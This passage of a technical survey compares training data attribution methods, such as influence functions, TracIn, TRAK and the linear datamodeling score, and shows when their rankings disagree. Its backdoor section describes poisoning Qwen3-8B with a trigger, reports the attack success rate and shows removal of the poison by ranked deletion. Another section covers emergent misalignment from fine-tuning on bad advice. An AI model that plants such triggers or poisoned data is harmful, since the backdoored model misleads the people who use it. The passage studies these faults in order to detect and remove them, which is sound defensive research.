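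The closest counterpart to the repeatability experiments is *From Behavior to Provenance* (2026), which studied models for tabular data rather than text. It ranked the synthetic tasks used to pretrain the models and compared the rankings across seeds and checkpoints. Stability was 0.85 for influence functions, 0.80 for TracIn, 0.78 for TRAK and 0.70 for hidden-state similarity. Grouping tasks by the mechanism that generated them raised the figures slightly, to between 0.72 and 0.91. If these stabilities behave like correlations, this noise would lower the correlation between influence functions and TracIn by less than a fifth.

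*Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) compared three pretraining runs at each of two model sizes, 160 million and 410 million parameters. The types of text that contributed most and least were broadly the same across seeds, except in one 410-million-parameter run where training had failed. Data order seemed to matter somewhat more than initial parameters, the opposite of what Nguyen and colleagues found for image classifiers. These results are for whole categories of text, so individual documents could still change rank within a category from one run to another.

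*Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) looks for the training examples that shape particular internal components of a language model. It reports that its rankings are highly consistent across seeds, and describes this as a check against incidental randomness in its pipeline. If the model itself stays the same across seeds, this is a weaker test than retraining.

A method can also account for this noise in its definition of influence. *f-INE* (2025) defines influence through a hypothesis test of whether an example's effect is distinguishable from training randomness. Over three training seeds, its scores varied 64% less than those of LESS, a gradient method for selecting fine-tuning data. Variation was measured as the standard deviation of each example's scores divided by the absolute value of their mean. Adding a large constant to every score would also lower this ratio without changing the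 ranking, so the result is only weak evidence that *f-INE* ranks examples more consistently across seeds.

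## When disagreement changes the practical result

A disagreement between two influence rankings matters in practice only if the rankings lead to different actions, such as deleting different documents, and those actions produce different results. Two developers may delete different documents and still end up with models that behave alike. The difference in results also has to be larger than the difference between two training runs on the same data.

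### What each use takes from a ranking

| Use | What it takes from the ranking | Disagreement that can change the result |
|---|---|---|
| Inspecting a few suspects | The top ten or twenty examples | Different kinds of example at the top |
| Removing harmful data | One end of the ranking, and the sign | Different examples near that end, or opposite signs |
| Selecting training data | The examples above a cut-off | Examples that cross the cut-off |
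| Paying contributors | Every score and its size | Almost any |
| Explaining one output | The top few examples and their real effect | Different causes, even if both look plausible |

Errors in an influence ranking matter least when a person inspects each example, because they can dismiss false leads. Large-scale removal happens without that review, so if the influence scores had the wrong sign, it would delete the most helpful examples.

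The order of the examples above the cut-off doesn't matter for data selection, but the cut-off for each query can be stricter than the total number of selected examples suggests. *STRIDE* (2026) describes a test that keeps 1,000 of 100,000 training examples, chosen by each example's best rank over all the queries for a task. If there are 100 queries and their top examples do not overlap, this rule keeps only the top ten for each query. Two methods then have to agree on each query's top ten to select the same examples.

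Two rankings select more of the same examples when the cut-off keeps more of the data. Any two selections of 60% of a data set share at least a third of their examples, and unrelated ones share 60% on average. In *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints*, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) kept the 60% of a text data set with the highest TRAK scores and fine-tuned GPT-2 on it. Scores computed with GPT-2 before fine-tuning gave similar results to scores computed after it, and both beat random selection.

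Settings outside the attribution method can also change the result. In the pretraining experiments of *DATE-LM*, the selection step adds random noise to the scores, and too much or too little noise could make a method do worse than random selection.

Payment is the most demanding use because two methods can rank contributors identically but lead to different payments. If three contributors share 1,000 euros in proportion to their scores, scores of 6, 3 and 1 give them 600, 300 and 100 euros, while scores of 9, 0.9 and 0.1 give them 900, 90 and 10. Contributors also usually lack access to the model, as Zhang and colleagues point out, so they would have to compute scores on a substitute. For a small image classifier, TRAK scores from a substitute with the same architecture had an LDS of 0.32, while scores from a larger network with a different architecture had an LDS of 0.10.

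A method that suits one use may not suit another. Paying for individual examples requires knowing the effect of each one, while a bulk deletion depends on their combined effect. *LoRIF* (2026) therefore reports separate tests of individual and combined effects. The test of individual effects took 2,550 training runs for only 50 removed examples because it averaged over 50 seeds.

### Mislabelled photographs

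Li and colleagues tested how much the choice of behaviour measure affects a search for wrong labels. They trained an image classifier on 45,000 CIFAR-10 photographs after mislabelling some of them. They then ranked the photographs by how much each harmed the model's behaviour on 5,000 other images with verified labels. They measured that behaviour by the loss, the logit of the correct class (the target logit) or the hard margin. They then removed the most harmful 10% of the photographs and retrained the model.

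The table shows the results with 20% of the labels wrong. Precision is the share of the listed photographs that really were mislabelled.

| Method | Behaviour measure | Precision, top 1% | Precision, top 10% | Accuracy change after removing top 10% (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TracIn | Loss | 0.810 | 0.537 | +1.06 |
| | Target logit | 0.970 | 0.831 | +3.20 |
| | Hard margin | 0.902 | 0.704 | +2.23 |
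| LiSSA | Loss | 0.964 | 0.651 | +1.40 |
| | Target logit | 0.995 | 0.492 | +0.11 |
| | Hard margin | 0.992 | 0.781 | +2.21 |
| Gradient dot product | Loss | 0.843 | 0.511 | +0.62 |
| | Target logit | 0.995 | 0.389 | -0.45 |
| | Hard margin | 0.899 | 0.514 | +0.24 |
| Hidden-state similarity | None | 0.246 | 0.219 | -2.70 |
| Random | None | 0.194 | 0.197 | -1.67 |

Changing the measure from loss to target logit raised the number of mislabelled photographs in TracIn's top 4,500 from about 2,400 to 3,700, but lowered LiSSA's number from about 2,900 to 2,200. Hidden-state similarity, which ignores labels, did barely better than chance.

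The best measure also depends on how much of the ranking someone uses. In the top 1%, the target logit was the most precise measure for all three gradient methods. Someone who uses LiSSA to pick 450 photographs to check by hand should therefore choose the target logit over the loss, but someone who plans to delete 4,500 photographs without looking at them should avoid the target logit.

The accuracy figures are noisy because they come from one retraining run for each of three seeds. Removing a random 1% of the data lowered accuracy by 2.6 points, but removing a random 5% lowered it by only 0.8, even though losing more data should do more harm. Differences of about a point therefore mean little. However, the difference between TracIn's gains with the loss and with the target logit is larger than the variation between seeds.

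Li and colleagues could identify the best measure because they knew which labels were wrong, which a user does not know. This may not matter much for TracIn, since the target logit was best at every noise rate from 5% to 40% and on all four network architectures. For LiSSA, the loss gave the best ranking at noise rates of 5% and 10%, and the hard margin did from 20% upwards, so a user would need to know roughly how many labels were wrong to choose between them.

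### Wrong answers and wrong explanations

In a second experiment, Li and colleagues fine-tuned the language model Qwen3-8B on ScienceQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions with written explanations. Of the 5,000 training examples, 500 ended in a wrong answer. One of these paired an explanation that a car key is about 2 inches long with the answer "2 feet". Another 500 had the right answer but an explanation copied from a different question.

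Each ranking's score is the area under its precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which here is about 0.10 for a random ranking and 1 for a perfect one. For finding wrong answers, measures based on the answer's logit or margin scored 0.64 to 0.94, while the loss on the explanation scored 0.11 to 0.13. The order reversed for finding wrong explanations, where the gradient dot product scored 0.60 with the loss on the explanation and 0.24 with the answer margin. The same reversal occurred in two other language models.

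A developer who used only one of these measures would miss most of one kind of fault. The disagreement between the rankings is useful here because both lists contain bad data worth removing. The default measure, the average loss over the whole response, handles wrong answers poorly. Li and colleagues attribute this to dilution, because a single answer token in a 50-token response has only 2% of the weight in the average.

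Hidden-state similarity alone scored no better than chance at finding wrong answers. It reached 0.98 when Li and colleagues added information about how both the training loss and the behaviour measure respond to the model's outputs. Adding only one of the two was not enough. The hidden states were therefore good enough for the task once both were included.

### A planted backdoor

Li and colleagues also planted a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes a model misbehave under particular conditions. They used 500 poisoned examples to teach Qwen3-8B to give a wrong answer when a question came from a "Review Set" and included a note about a "calibration protocol". Another 500 examples had the same note but came from a "Practice Set" and kept the correct answer. The fine-tuned model gave the planted answer to 80.9% of the test questions that met both conditions, a share called the attack success rate.

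They then removed the 500 highest-ranked examples, 10% of the data, and retrained.

| Removed examples | Share of the poison removed | Attack success rate afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| TracIn, answer logit | 0.843 | 0.053 |
| TracIn, answer margin | 0.747 | 0.051 |
| TracIn, loss on the whole response | 0.503 | 0.563 |
| TracIn, loss on the explanation | 0.113 | 0.795 |
| Gradient dot product, answer logit | 0.223 | 0.795 |
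| Hidden-state similarity | 0.487 | 0.568 |
| Random | 0.105 | 0.809 |
| All the poisoned examples | 1.000 | 0.050 |

Removing training examples according to their influence on the answer logit or the answer margin eliminated the backdoor, but using their influence on the loss on the explanation did not. The margin left about 126 poisoned examples in the data and the logit left about 78, yet both removals worked as well as removing all the poison. The remaining examples were apparently too few to teach the rule.

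The two intermediate success rates are averages over three runs that differed widely, which suggests that the backdoor disappeared in some runs and survived in others. Training noise can also make a removal look successful. When LESS used the loss on the whole response, it removed barely more poison than random deletion, but the average attack success rate still fell to 0.62.

The similarity method's list would also mislead someone trying to explain a wrong answer. Examples that pair the trigger note with a correct answer made up 21% of the list, compared with 10% of a random list. These examples seem likely to have caused the error because they contain the trigger note, but they train the model to answer correctly.

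TracIn's success depended on the query and the model. When the query lacked the trigger, or when the behaviour measure tracked the correct answer instead of the planted one, no measure gave an AUPRC above 0.31, compared with TracIn's best of 0.87. On Llama-3.1-8B, which learned a weaker backdoor, hidden-state similarity found the poison better than TracIn with the answer logit (0.63 against 0.46).

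### Image generators: similar tops, different tails

In *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution*, Liu, Serrà and colleagues (2026) compared attribution methods on diffusion models, including TID, a gradient method they propose. Two of the other methods, CLIP and DINO, are general image encoders that measure visual similarity without using the diffusion model. For a generated picture of skateboarding, every method's eight highest-ranked training images showed skateboarding scenes. The eight lowest-ranked images differed much more between methods. DINO's included food displays, while TID's included dim night scenes.

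They warn that agreement at the top is not by itself evidence that a ranking is faithful to the model, because the encoders produced plausible lists from appearance alone. Their retraining experiments support this warning. They took the top-ranked 2% of training images for each of 20 generated images, removed all these training images together and retrained. They then regenerated the 20 images from the same starting noise and measured how reliably they changed more than after random removal. A score of 0.5 means no difference from random removal, and 1 means complete separation. On a set of paintings, CLIP scored 0.59, DINO 0.57 and TID 0.89.

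The encoders' lists overlapped more between queries than TID's did, so retraining left out fewer paintings (21% and 24% of the set, compared with 29% for TID). This probably explains only a small part of the gap. On another data set, halving the number of images removed per query lowered one method's score by only 0.07.

The method with the more plausible list of top-ranked training examples can be the less accurate one. For a generated car, CLIP and DINO ranked mostly cars at the top, while D-TRAK also included boats, aircraft and a dog. But D-TRAK scored slightly higher in the retraining test on the same data set, with 0.67 compared with 0.61 for CLIP and 0.63 for DINO.

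The image lists are weak evidence about how often methods agree at the top of their rankings. Liu and colleagues present them only as illustrations, with one query per data set. Eight images are a tiny part of the roughly 2,400 removed for each skateboarding query, and lists that show the same subject may contain different images.

A high correlation does not guarantee the same result. In the same study, TIDE, a faster method trained to reproduce TID's rankings, had a Spearman correlation of 0.89 with TID on the paintings. Removing the training examples TID ranked highest reduced the similarity between the original and regenerated pictures by 19.3%, but removing those TIDE ranked highest reduced it by only 13.7%. On CIFAR-10, where the correlation was 0.87, the two methods did about equally well.

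Differences in the tail of the rankings matter little for inspecting or removing training examples, but they determine which contributors would earn the least under a payment scheme. Liu and colleagues urge caution about using the scores for compensation or copyright claims, because a score alone does not establish copying or a right to payment.

### Bad advice and different models

Fine-tuning a language model on bad advice in one field can make it give harmful answers in others, an effect called emergent misalignment. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, after which about 45% of its answers to unrelated test questions were misaligned. They then removed a fifth of the examples and retrained with 12 different seeds. Random removal barely changed the rate. Removing the most influential fifth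 lowered it to about 40%, and removing the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55%, so someone who misread the sign of the scores would have made the model more misaligned.

EK-FAC and the gradient cosine gave similar results, so the choice between them mattered little for this task. The choice of model mattered more. Rankings of the same automotive advice computed with different models mostly had Spearman correlations of 0.3 to 0.6, and some correlations for career and educational advice were negative. Rankings from different seeds of the same model correlated at 0.75 to 0.85, so training noise does not explain the disagreement.

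The models' rankings differed on which examples were most influential, but they had enough in common to be useful for filtering. On every model tested, removing the most influential fifth of examples by that model's own scores led to less misalignment than removing the least influential fifth. When Paulo and colleagues filtered OLMo's data using other models' scores, that also helped, though generally less than using OLMo's own.

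Removing the most influential fifth had a modest effect, probably because it takes little bad advice to cause misalignment. Training on a random 5% of the examples, about 300, caused roughly as much misalignment as training on the full set. Influence rankings made a larger difference when they were used to choose the training examples. Compared with training on a random tenth, training on only the most influential tenth gave a misalignment rate about 20 points higher, and training on only the least influential tenth gave one about 20 points lower. Kowal and colleagues found something similar in mixed data, where training on only the highest-ranked 10% to 20% could produce a more "evil" model than training on everything.

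The ranking that best detects harmful text may not be the best one for preventing harmful behaviour. Paulo and colleagues compared EK-FAC with WildGuard, a classifier that detects harmful text. In a mixture of good and bad advice, WildGuard told the two apart almost perfectly, with an area under the curve of 0.9998 against 0.917 for EK-FAC. But removing EK-FAC's top fifth of examples reduced misalignment slightly more than removing WildGuard's top fifth, even though it took out fewer bad examples.

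### When disagreement is harmless

Two methods may rank different copies of the same text highest. Suppose a false date appears in fifty copies of one article, and each method's top ten consists of ten different copies. The overlap is zero, but anyone who inspects either list finds the same article. The disagreement is also harmless if the goal is deletion, since removing either set leaves forty copies in place. It would matter if the rankings determined payment and the copies belonged to different publishers.

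Disagreement about how to rank examples with almost no influence is also harmless, even though it can bring tau close to zero. Payment is again an exception if the corpus is large. If ten documents score 5 each and a million others score 0.001 each, the million together would receive 95% of the money.

Finally, many different sets of examples can produce the same result. Removing each of TracIn's two best lists disabled the backdoor equally well, though the lists contained different numbers of poisoned examples. In the BERT removal test, taking out quite different lists of 500 examples overturned predictions about equally often. Such disagreement is harmless only for the tested result. If removing either of two lists changes an output, the test does not show which list better explains that output.

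### When agreement misleads

Methods can agree because they share a bias. For example, both the gradient dot product and influence functions tend to rank examples with very large gradients first. Methods can also agree because they use the same measure of the model's behaviour. In the backdoor experiment, the gradient dot product, TRAK and LESS all did slightly worse than chance at finding the poisoned examples when they used the loss on the whole response. Any agreement between their rankings would have reflected that shared measure, so adding a fourth method that used it would not have made the result more trustworthy.

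Two attribution methods that use the same checkpoint can agree because they share noise specific to that checkpoint. A developer might delete the documents that both methods rank as harmful, retrain with a new seed and see no improvement. This is less of a problem for someone who only wants to explain that particular checkpoint.

### Picking the method that gives the wanted answer

When methods disagree, someone with a claim to defend can choose the one that supports it. A publisher could report the method that ranks its articles highest, and the model's developer could report the one that ranks them lowest. Li and colleagues combined four gradient methods with four behaviour measures in experiments on Qwen3-8B, which gives 16 rankings. If the rankings were independent, a document with no influence would have a 56% chance of reaching the top 5% of at least one of them. Real rankings overlap,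 so the chance is usually lower, but still higher than the 5% that a reader of a single reported ranking would assume.

The same thing can happen without any intention to mislead. A researcher who tries several methods and keeps the one with the most convincing list tends to favour examples that resemble the query. In the diffusion experiments, the image encoders produced such lists and did worse than TID at finding the images that mattered.

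## Testing and choosing a method

Choosing the test before looking at any influence ranking guards against keeping the ranking that looks most convincing. The test also has to suit the decision, because each test measures a different kind of influence.

| Test | Question it answers | Training runs | Noise | Methods it favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out retraining | What changes if one example goes? | One per example and seed | Very high for neural networks | Influence functions, on simple models |
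| LDS | How does the output vary across random subsets of the data? | 100 to 500, shared by all methods and queries | Moderate, lower with many queries | Additive scores that approximate retraining |
| Removing the top examples | What changes if this whole list goes? | A few per list, plus a random control | High for short lists | Methods that find examples with a large joint effect |
| Planted examples | Does the method find this known kind of example? | One or a few, shared by all methods | Varies widely between methods | Methods that respond to whatever sets the planted examples apart |
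| Task benchmarks | Does the ranking help with this task? | None, or one per selection | Often as large as the differences | Varies by task |

Leave-one-out retraining is the most literal test, but on neural networks it hardly separates good methods from useless ones. Deng and colleagues used it to test nine methods in the *dattri* benchmark. On logistic regression, all nine beat random scores, and TRAK and most versions of influence functions did so by a wide margin. On neural networks, all nine were close to random, probably because of training noise, although six of them beat random on LDS.

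### The linear datamodeling score

LDS replaces single removals with large random ones. Park and colleagues define the procedure as follows:

1. Draw $m$ random subsets $S_1,\dots,S_m$ of the training set, all of the same size, often half of the data.
2. Train a model on each subset and record its output $f(q;S_j)$ on the query, averaged over several seeds if possible.
3. For each subset, add up the method's scores $\tau_i(q)$ for the examples in it. This sum is the method's prediction.
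4. Compute Spearman's rho between the predictions and the recorded outputs.

$$\mathrm{LDS}(q)=\rho\Bigl(\bigl\{f(q;S_j)\bigr\}_{j=1}^{m},\ \bigl\{\textstyle\sum_{z_i\in S_j}\tau_i(q)\bigr\}_{j=1}^{m}\Bigr)$$

The reported LDS is an average over many queries. Park and colleagues say that 100 to 500 trained models are enough. *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution* (2025) uses 100 random halves of the training data for image classifiers and 64 for diffusion models, while *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) varies the share of the data it keeps from 10% to 70%. The same trained models can be reused for every query and method, so computing LDS takes little extra compute once someone has published a collection of them. Without one, LDS and leave-one-out retraining take too much compute even for tuning a method's settings, according to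 *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution* (2025).

Training noise pulls LDS towards zero, as it does other correlations between noisy scores. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, measured how much. If $\lambda$ is the variance between seeds divided by the variance between subsets, averaging over $R$ seeds per subset gives

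$$\mathrm{LDS}_{\text{observed}}\approx\frac{\mathrm{LDS}_{\text{noise-free}}}{\sqrt{1+\lambda/R}}.$$

Their median estimates of $\lambda$ give these shares of the noise-free score:

| Model and data | $\lambda$ | 1 seed | 5 seeds | 20 seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9, CIFAR-10 | 3.43 | 48% | 77% | 92% |
| GPT-2, WikiText-2 | 0.39 | 85% | 96% | 99% |
| BERT, QNLI (question answering) | 0.19 | 92% | 98% | 100% |

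For any one query, the noise shrinks every method's expected score by the same factor, so it does not favour one method over another. But it makes scores from different data sets or protocols hard to compare. For example, an LDS of 0.40 on CIFAR-10 with five seeds would be 0.52 without noise.

Vary and colleagues correct for this by estimating the noise variance from the differences between two seeds on the same subset, then subtracting it. This let them reproduce the usual five-seed LDS with two to five times fewer training runs. They also correct a second bias, which comes from computing Spearman's rho on few subsets. On CIFAR-10, 32 subsets with the correction were as accurate as 96 without it, and four subsets gave a typical error of about 3%.

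The four-subset result depends on averaging over many queries, because the correction removes bias but not random error. For a single query, a Spearman correlation over ten subsets has a standard error of about 0.33 when the true value is near zero. Ten training runs are therefore too few to tell whether a method's LDS for one unwanted answer is 0.2 or 0.5.

### LDS as a common yardstick

Park and colleagues make a good case for LDS. Inspecting lists by eye is subjective, and results on tasks such as finding wrong labels depend on how the task is set up. LDS is a number, applies to any kind of data, and tests an assumption that underlies most attribution methods, at least implicitly, that their scores add up to a prediction about retraining. Because so many papers report LDS, readers can also make comparisons that nobody planned.

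But a method can score badly on LDS because it estimates a local change. In the earlier two-parameter model, the gradient dot product scored example A at 2.1 and B at 1.0, while retraining to the minimum gave 1.2 and 5.05. Suppose the random subsets are all the same size and differ only in how many copies of A and B they contain, so one more A means one fewer B. The dot product predicts better results for subsets with more copies of A, but retraining gives better results for those with more copies of B. If the effects are additive, the LDS is -1, even though the dot product correctly describes a single small gradient step.

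Damped influence functions, which estimate a restricted response, can score lower in the same way. Li and colleagues advise comparing a method only with a reference that has the same specification, which is right for judging how well the method estimates its own target. But someone who plans to retrain still has reason to prefer the method with the higher LDS, even if the methods were designed to estimate different things.

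LDS is also a poor measure of how well a method identifies the most influential examples. If effects add up, each example contributes to the variation between subsets roughly in proportion to its squared influence. Suppose ten examples have an influence of 5, and 10,000 others have influences of 0.2 or -0.2 in equal numbers. The squares sum to 250 for the ten and 400 for the rest. A method that scores the ten correctly and gives the rest zero would reach a correlation of about 0.62, while one that scores the 10,000 correctly and gives the ten zero would reach 0.78, even though its list would be useless to someone who wants to read the ten most influential documents.

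Adding the same constant to every score leaves LDS unchanged when all subsets have the same size, so a good LDS does not show that the scores have the right signs. Summing scores also misses interactions between documents, as *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) points out. If a document raises the output when a second document is absent and lowers it by the same amount when the second is present, its average effect can be zero, and no single score describes both effects.

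Zhang and colleagues also object that LDS evaluates scores for a type of model and a training procedure, not for one trained model. In their experiment, TRAK scores from GPT-2 before fine-tuning had an LDS of 0.18, slightly above the 0.16 of scores from the fine-tuned model. Scores computed before fine-tuning can help predict its effects, but they contain no information about the particular run that produced the fine-tuned model.

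### Removing a list and planting examples

For someone who intends to delete data, the test that most closely matches that use is removing the highest-ranked examples and retraining. A variant called the brittleness test counts how many top-ranked examples must be removed before a prediction flips. Both tests need new training runs for each ranking, so the compute required grows with the number of methods and queries.

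A removal test needs a random control of the same size. In their paper on the attribution library *Bergson*, Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) used MAGIC to find the training tokens behind a 7-billion-parameter model's knowledge of biosecurity. Removing the top 10% of tokens raised the loss on biosecurity questions by 0.062, compared with 0.003 for a random 10%. It also helps to measure performance on unrelated questions, because a method could pass the test by choosing examples that matter for everything the model does.

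Testing with planted examples takes fewer training runs. Researchers can add examples designed to cause a recognisable behaviour, train the model once, and check which methods rank those examples highly. A second run without them should confirm that they cause the behaviour. The result can still depend on the random seed. In Li and colleagues' backdoor experiment, the AUPRC of hidden-state similarity had a standard deviation of 0.28 over three seeds, compared with 0.03 for TracIn with the answer logit.

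The method that is best at finding planted examples may not be the best at predicting their effect. In *From Behavior to Provenance*, the method that best recovered the known origin of a behaviour was not the best in the retraining test. Planted examples often share a style that makes them easy to find, so a test that uses them should include decoys that look similar but teach the correct behaviour.

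### Benchmark results from 2025 and 2026

*DATE-LM* tests attribution methods on three tasks: selecting training data, finding toxic examples, and tracing facts to the training texts they were learned from. One version of the toxicity task includes decoys, which are safe replies to requests that look harmful. In the fact-tracing task, the benchmark consistently replaces names in the training texts, for example Microsoft with Google, so that word overlap alone does not identify the right texts.

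The table shows the average accuracy of a 1-billion-parameter model after pretraining on selected data, starting from its 30,000-step checkpoint. The results for the other two tasks are for Llama 3.1 8B.

| Method | Pretraining selection, accuracy | Toxic examples, AUPRC | The same with decoys | Facts, recall in top 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 49.83 | | | |
| BM25 | 50.26 | | | 0.313 |
| Hidden-state similarity | 50.23 | 0.989 | 0.585 | 0.625 |
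| Gradient cosine | 50.26 | 0.567 | 0.442 | 0.626 |
| Gradient dot product | | 0.371 | 0.234 | 0.226 |
| LESS | | 0.627 | 0.372 | 0.491 |
| Text classifier | 50.63 | 0.827 | 0.817 | |

(The classifiers are one for educational value in the first task and WildGuard in the second.)

For selecting pretraining data, the gradient cosine did no better than BM25, although it took 11 times as much computation as training on random data. In a fine-tuning test with Llama 3 8B, a weighted form of hidden-state similarity scored 62.4 on MMLU, a broad knowledge test. The gradient cosine scored 58.4, and three random selections scored between 59.4 and 60.9. No other method beat the best random selection by more than a point on any of the three fine-tuning tasks. Deng and colleagues left data selection out of the *dattri* benchmark because earlier work had found it problematic as a test of attribution.

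*DATE-LM*'s claim that attribution methods consistently beat the simple baselines at tracing facts is too strong for the 8-billion-parameter model. There, the gradient cosine does about as well as hidden-state similarity, and the gradient dot product does worse than BM25. The gradient cosine had a clear lead only on Pythia 1B, with a recall of 0.493 against 0.376.

Adding careful refusals as decoys to the toxicity filtering test lowered the score of hidden-state similarity from 0.989 to 0.585 on the larger Llama model, but hardly changed WildGuard's. A developer whose data contains careful refusals should therefore give little weight to results from a test without them.

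Methods that follow the training run score highest on LDS. Quirke and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on Wikipedia text and retrained it 400 times. MAGIC scored 0.98, SOURCE 0.39, EK-FAC 0.26 and TrackStar 0.18. MAGIC's score probably depends on repeating the original run's random choices. Vary and colleagues' noise estimate for GPT-2 implies that a perfect prediction of the average outcome would score only about 0.85 if each subset were retrained once with a new seed.

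Scores for the same method also differ between protocols. Vary and colleagues report an LDS of 0.46 for EK-FAC on GPT-2, where Quirke and colleagues found 0.26. The higher figure comes from different training settings and from averaging the scores of ten models and the outputs of five seeds. Combining LDS results from different papers in one table could easily reverse the order of two methods.

### A procedure for choosing

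1. **Write down the behaviour, the intervention and the training response that the decision needs.** Deleting data before the next training run calls for removing a group and retraining with a new seed. Explaining a deployed model's answer concerns that one model. If no single output captures the behaviour, Quirke and colleagues suggest having a language model grade many sampled answers and using the grades to build a loss.
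2. **Drop or adapt methods that do not match.** Often a different behaviour measure is enough. MAGIC and SOURCE drop out if nobody saved checkpoints and retraining is impossible.
3. **Measure each method's repeatability.** Use models trained with different seeds for decisions about future training. For one existing model, vary only the method's own randomness.
4. **Compare the remaining methods only at the depth of the list that someone will use.** If two methods give nearly the same top 50 and only the top 50 matters, keep the cheaper one.
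5. **Test the examples on which they disagree,** by retraining or with planted examples.
6. **Take the cheapest method that passes.** Set the pass mark before the test, for instance an effect larger than that of random removal by more than the spread between seeds.
7. **Report the specification with the result,** including how many methods and behaviour measures were tried.

Quirke and colleagues give simpler advice, which is to use the method closest to full differentiation through training that the budget allows. This is a reasonable default when no test is possible and the question concerns a training run. When a test is possible, the *DATE-LM* results are a good reason to include similarity, because methods that need more computation sometimes perform no better.

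### A worked case with ten training runs

The numbers in this example are illustrative. A company fine-tunes a language model on 5,000 customer-service dialogues. The model then wrongly tells 62% of customers who ask about water damage that the warranty covers it. The company wants to delete up to 50 dialogues before the next fine-tuning run, and it can do ten runs for testing.

The behaviour measure is the margin of "yes" over "no" at the start of the answer, averaged over 20 phrasings of the question. The intervention is deleting 50 dialogues together. The training response is fine-tuning the same base model again with a new seed.

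Datamodels are ruled out because they need far too many training runs. MAGIC is ruled out because it describes one particular run, and the next run will have a different seed. EK-FAC, TracIn and gradient cosine remain candidates if they use the answer margin instead of the loss on the whole response. Hidden-state similarity also remains a candidate if the query includes the unwanted answer, so that the comparison covers more than the topic.

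The first two runs repeat the fine-tuning on all the data with new seeds. With the existing model, this gives the company three models for measuring each method's repeatability and how much the error rate varies with the seed alone. Across seeds, each method's top-50 lists share at least 38 examples, where chance would give 0.5, so all four methods are repeatable enough. The company then averages each method's scores over the three models. With averaged scores, the three gradient methods share at least 44 of their top 50 examples, so the company uses the gradient cosine, which needs the least compute, to represent all three. The gradient cosine shares only 30 of its top 50 with hidden-state similarity.

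The remaining eight runs test the 20 dialogues that appear on only one of the two lists. Every test also removes the 30 shared dialogues because, if left in, they might still produce the error and hide the effect of the other 20.

| Runs | Dialogues removed | Share of wrong answers (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | None | 58%, 66% |
| 3–5 | Top 50 by hidden-state similarity | 39%, 45%, 42% |
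| 6–8 | Top 50 by gradient cosine | 12%, 9%, 18% |
| 9–10 | The 30 shared dialogues and 20 random ones | 41%, 47% |

The company measures these shares on phrasings it did not use for the rankings, and checks that answers to other questions stay equally good. Removing the 30 shared dialogues lowers the error rate from about 62% to 44%. Also removing the 20 found only by similarity barely changes that rate, while also removing the 20 found only by the gradient cosine lowers it to 13%. When the company reads both sets, it finds that the similarity-only dialogues discuss water damage and state the rule correctly, while the gradient-only dialogues never mention water but include a promise that the warranty covers "any accident".

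The company therefore uses the gradient cosine. If both lists had lowered the error rate to about 13%, it would have used similarity, which doesn't require computing gradients. With only three runs per list, a small difference would not have been enough to choose between the methods. Even if the lists were equally good, all three runs for the gradient cosine would beat all three for similarity one time in 20.

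Its report should give the method, the answer margin, the averaging over three models, the depth of 50 and the number of methods it considered. It can claim that deleting these 50 dialogues together lowers the error rate in new fine-tuning runs, but not that the first dialogue on the list matters more than the fortieth, or that the same 50 explain any particular answer by the existing model.

If the company can do only one or two runs, it could plant examples instead. It might add 30 dialogues with a false promise about an invented product and 30 decoys that describe the same product correctly, then check which methods rank the false promises above the decoys. This tests all four methods at once, but only on an error that the company made up.

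### Combining rankings

Averaging two rankings is tempting when no test has settled which is better. Suppose two methods' scores have the same spread and correlate with the target at $a$ and $b$, and with each other at $r$. Their average then correlates with the target at

$$\frac{a+b}{\sqrt{2(1+r)}}.$$

If both methods reach 0.5 and their errors are independent, $r$ is 0.25 and the average reaches 0.63. If they share most of their errors and $r$ is 0.9, the average reaches only 0.51. Averaging with a much weaker method can give a lower score than using the better method alone. With $a=0.5$, $b=0.1$ and independent errors, the average reaches 0.41.

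Averaging works best across runs of the same method on models trained with different seeds, because the runs estimate the same target and their errors are largely independent. Vary and colleagues describe the gain with the same kind of formula as for training noise. If the noise in one run's predictions has three times the variance of the signal, a single run reaches 50% of the LDS that unlimited averaging would give, and ten runs reach 88%. In most of their tests, two runs were enough to predict the LDS of larger averages to within 0.01.

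Averaging methods that have different targets mixes the answers to different questions. If two methods give exact but uncorrelated answers to two questions, their average correlates at 0.71 with each, so it is less accurate for either question than the right method. An example that ranks first for one question and near the bottom for the other ends up in the middle, where someone checking the top of the list will miss it. Someone cleaning data that contains both wrong answers and wrong explanations, as in the science-question experiment, would do better to inspect the top of each method's list separately.

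### When no retraining is affordable

One can test a highly ranked document's local effect without retraining by taking one small gradient step on it, measuring the behaviour, and then restoring the original parameters. If the step makes the unwanted answer more likely, it is reasonable to conclude that further training on the document would strengthen that answer. The test does not show that the document originally caused the answer, or that deleting the document would help.

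Removal tests take less compute on a smaller model. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, TRAK scores from DistilGPT2, which has two-thirds of GPT-2's parameters, predicted GPT-2's retraining results almost as well as GPT-2's own scores did (an LDS of 0.165 against 0.169). Scores from a model with 3% of the parameters reached an LDS of 0.104. Results from a smaller model of the same family are therefore useful evidence, but applying them to the large model still assumes that they carry over.

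Reading the highly ranked documents can also show that the false warranty rule was in the training data, where the model could have learned it. Someone with only this evidence can publish the list as candidates for inspection, along with the specification and the method's repeatability. Claims about what would happen without those documents, or about what share of an answer a contributor is responsible for, need a retraining test.
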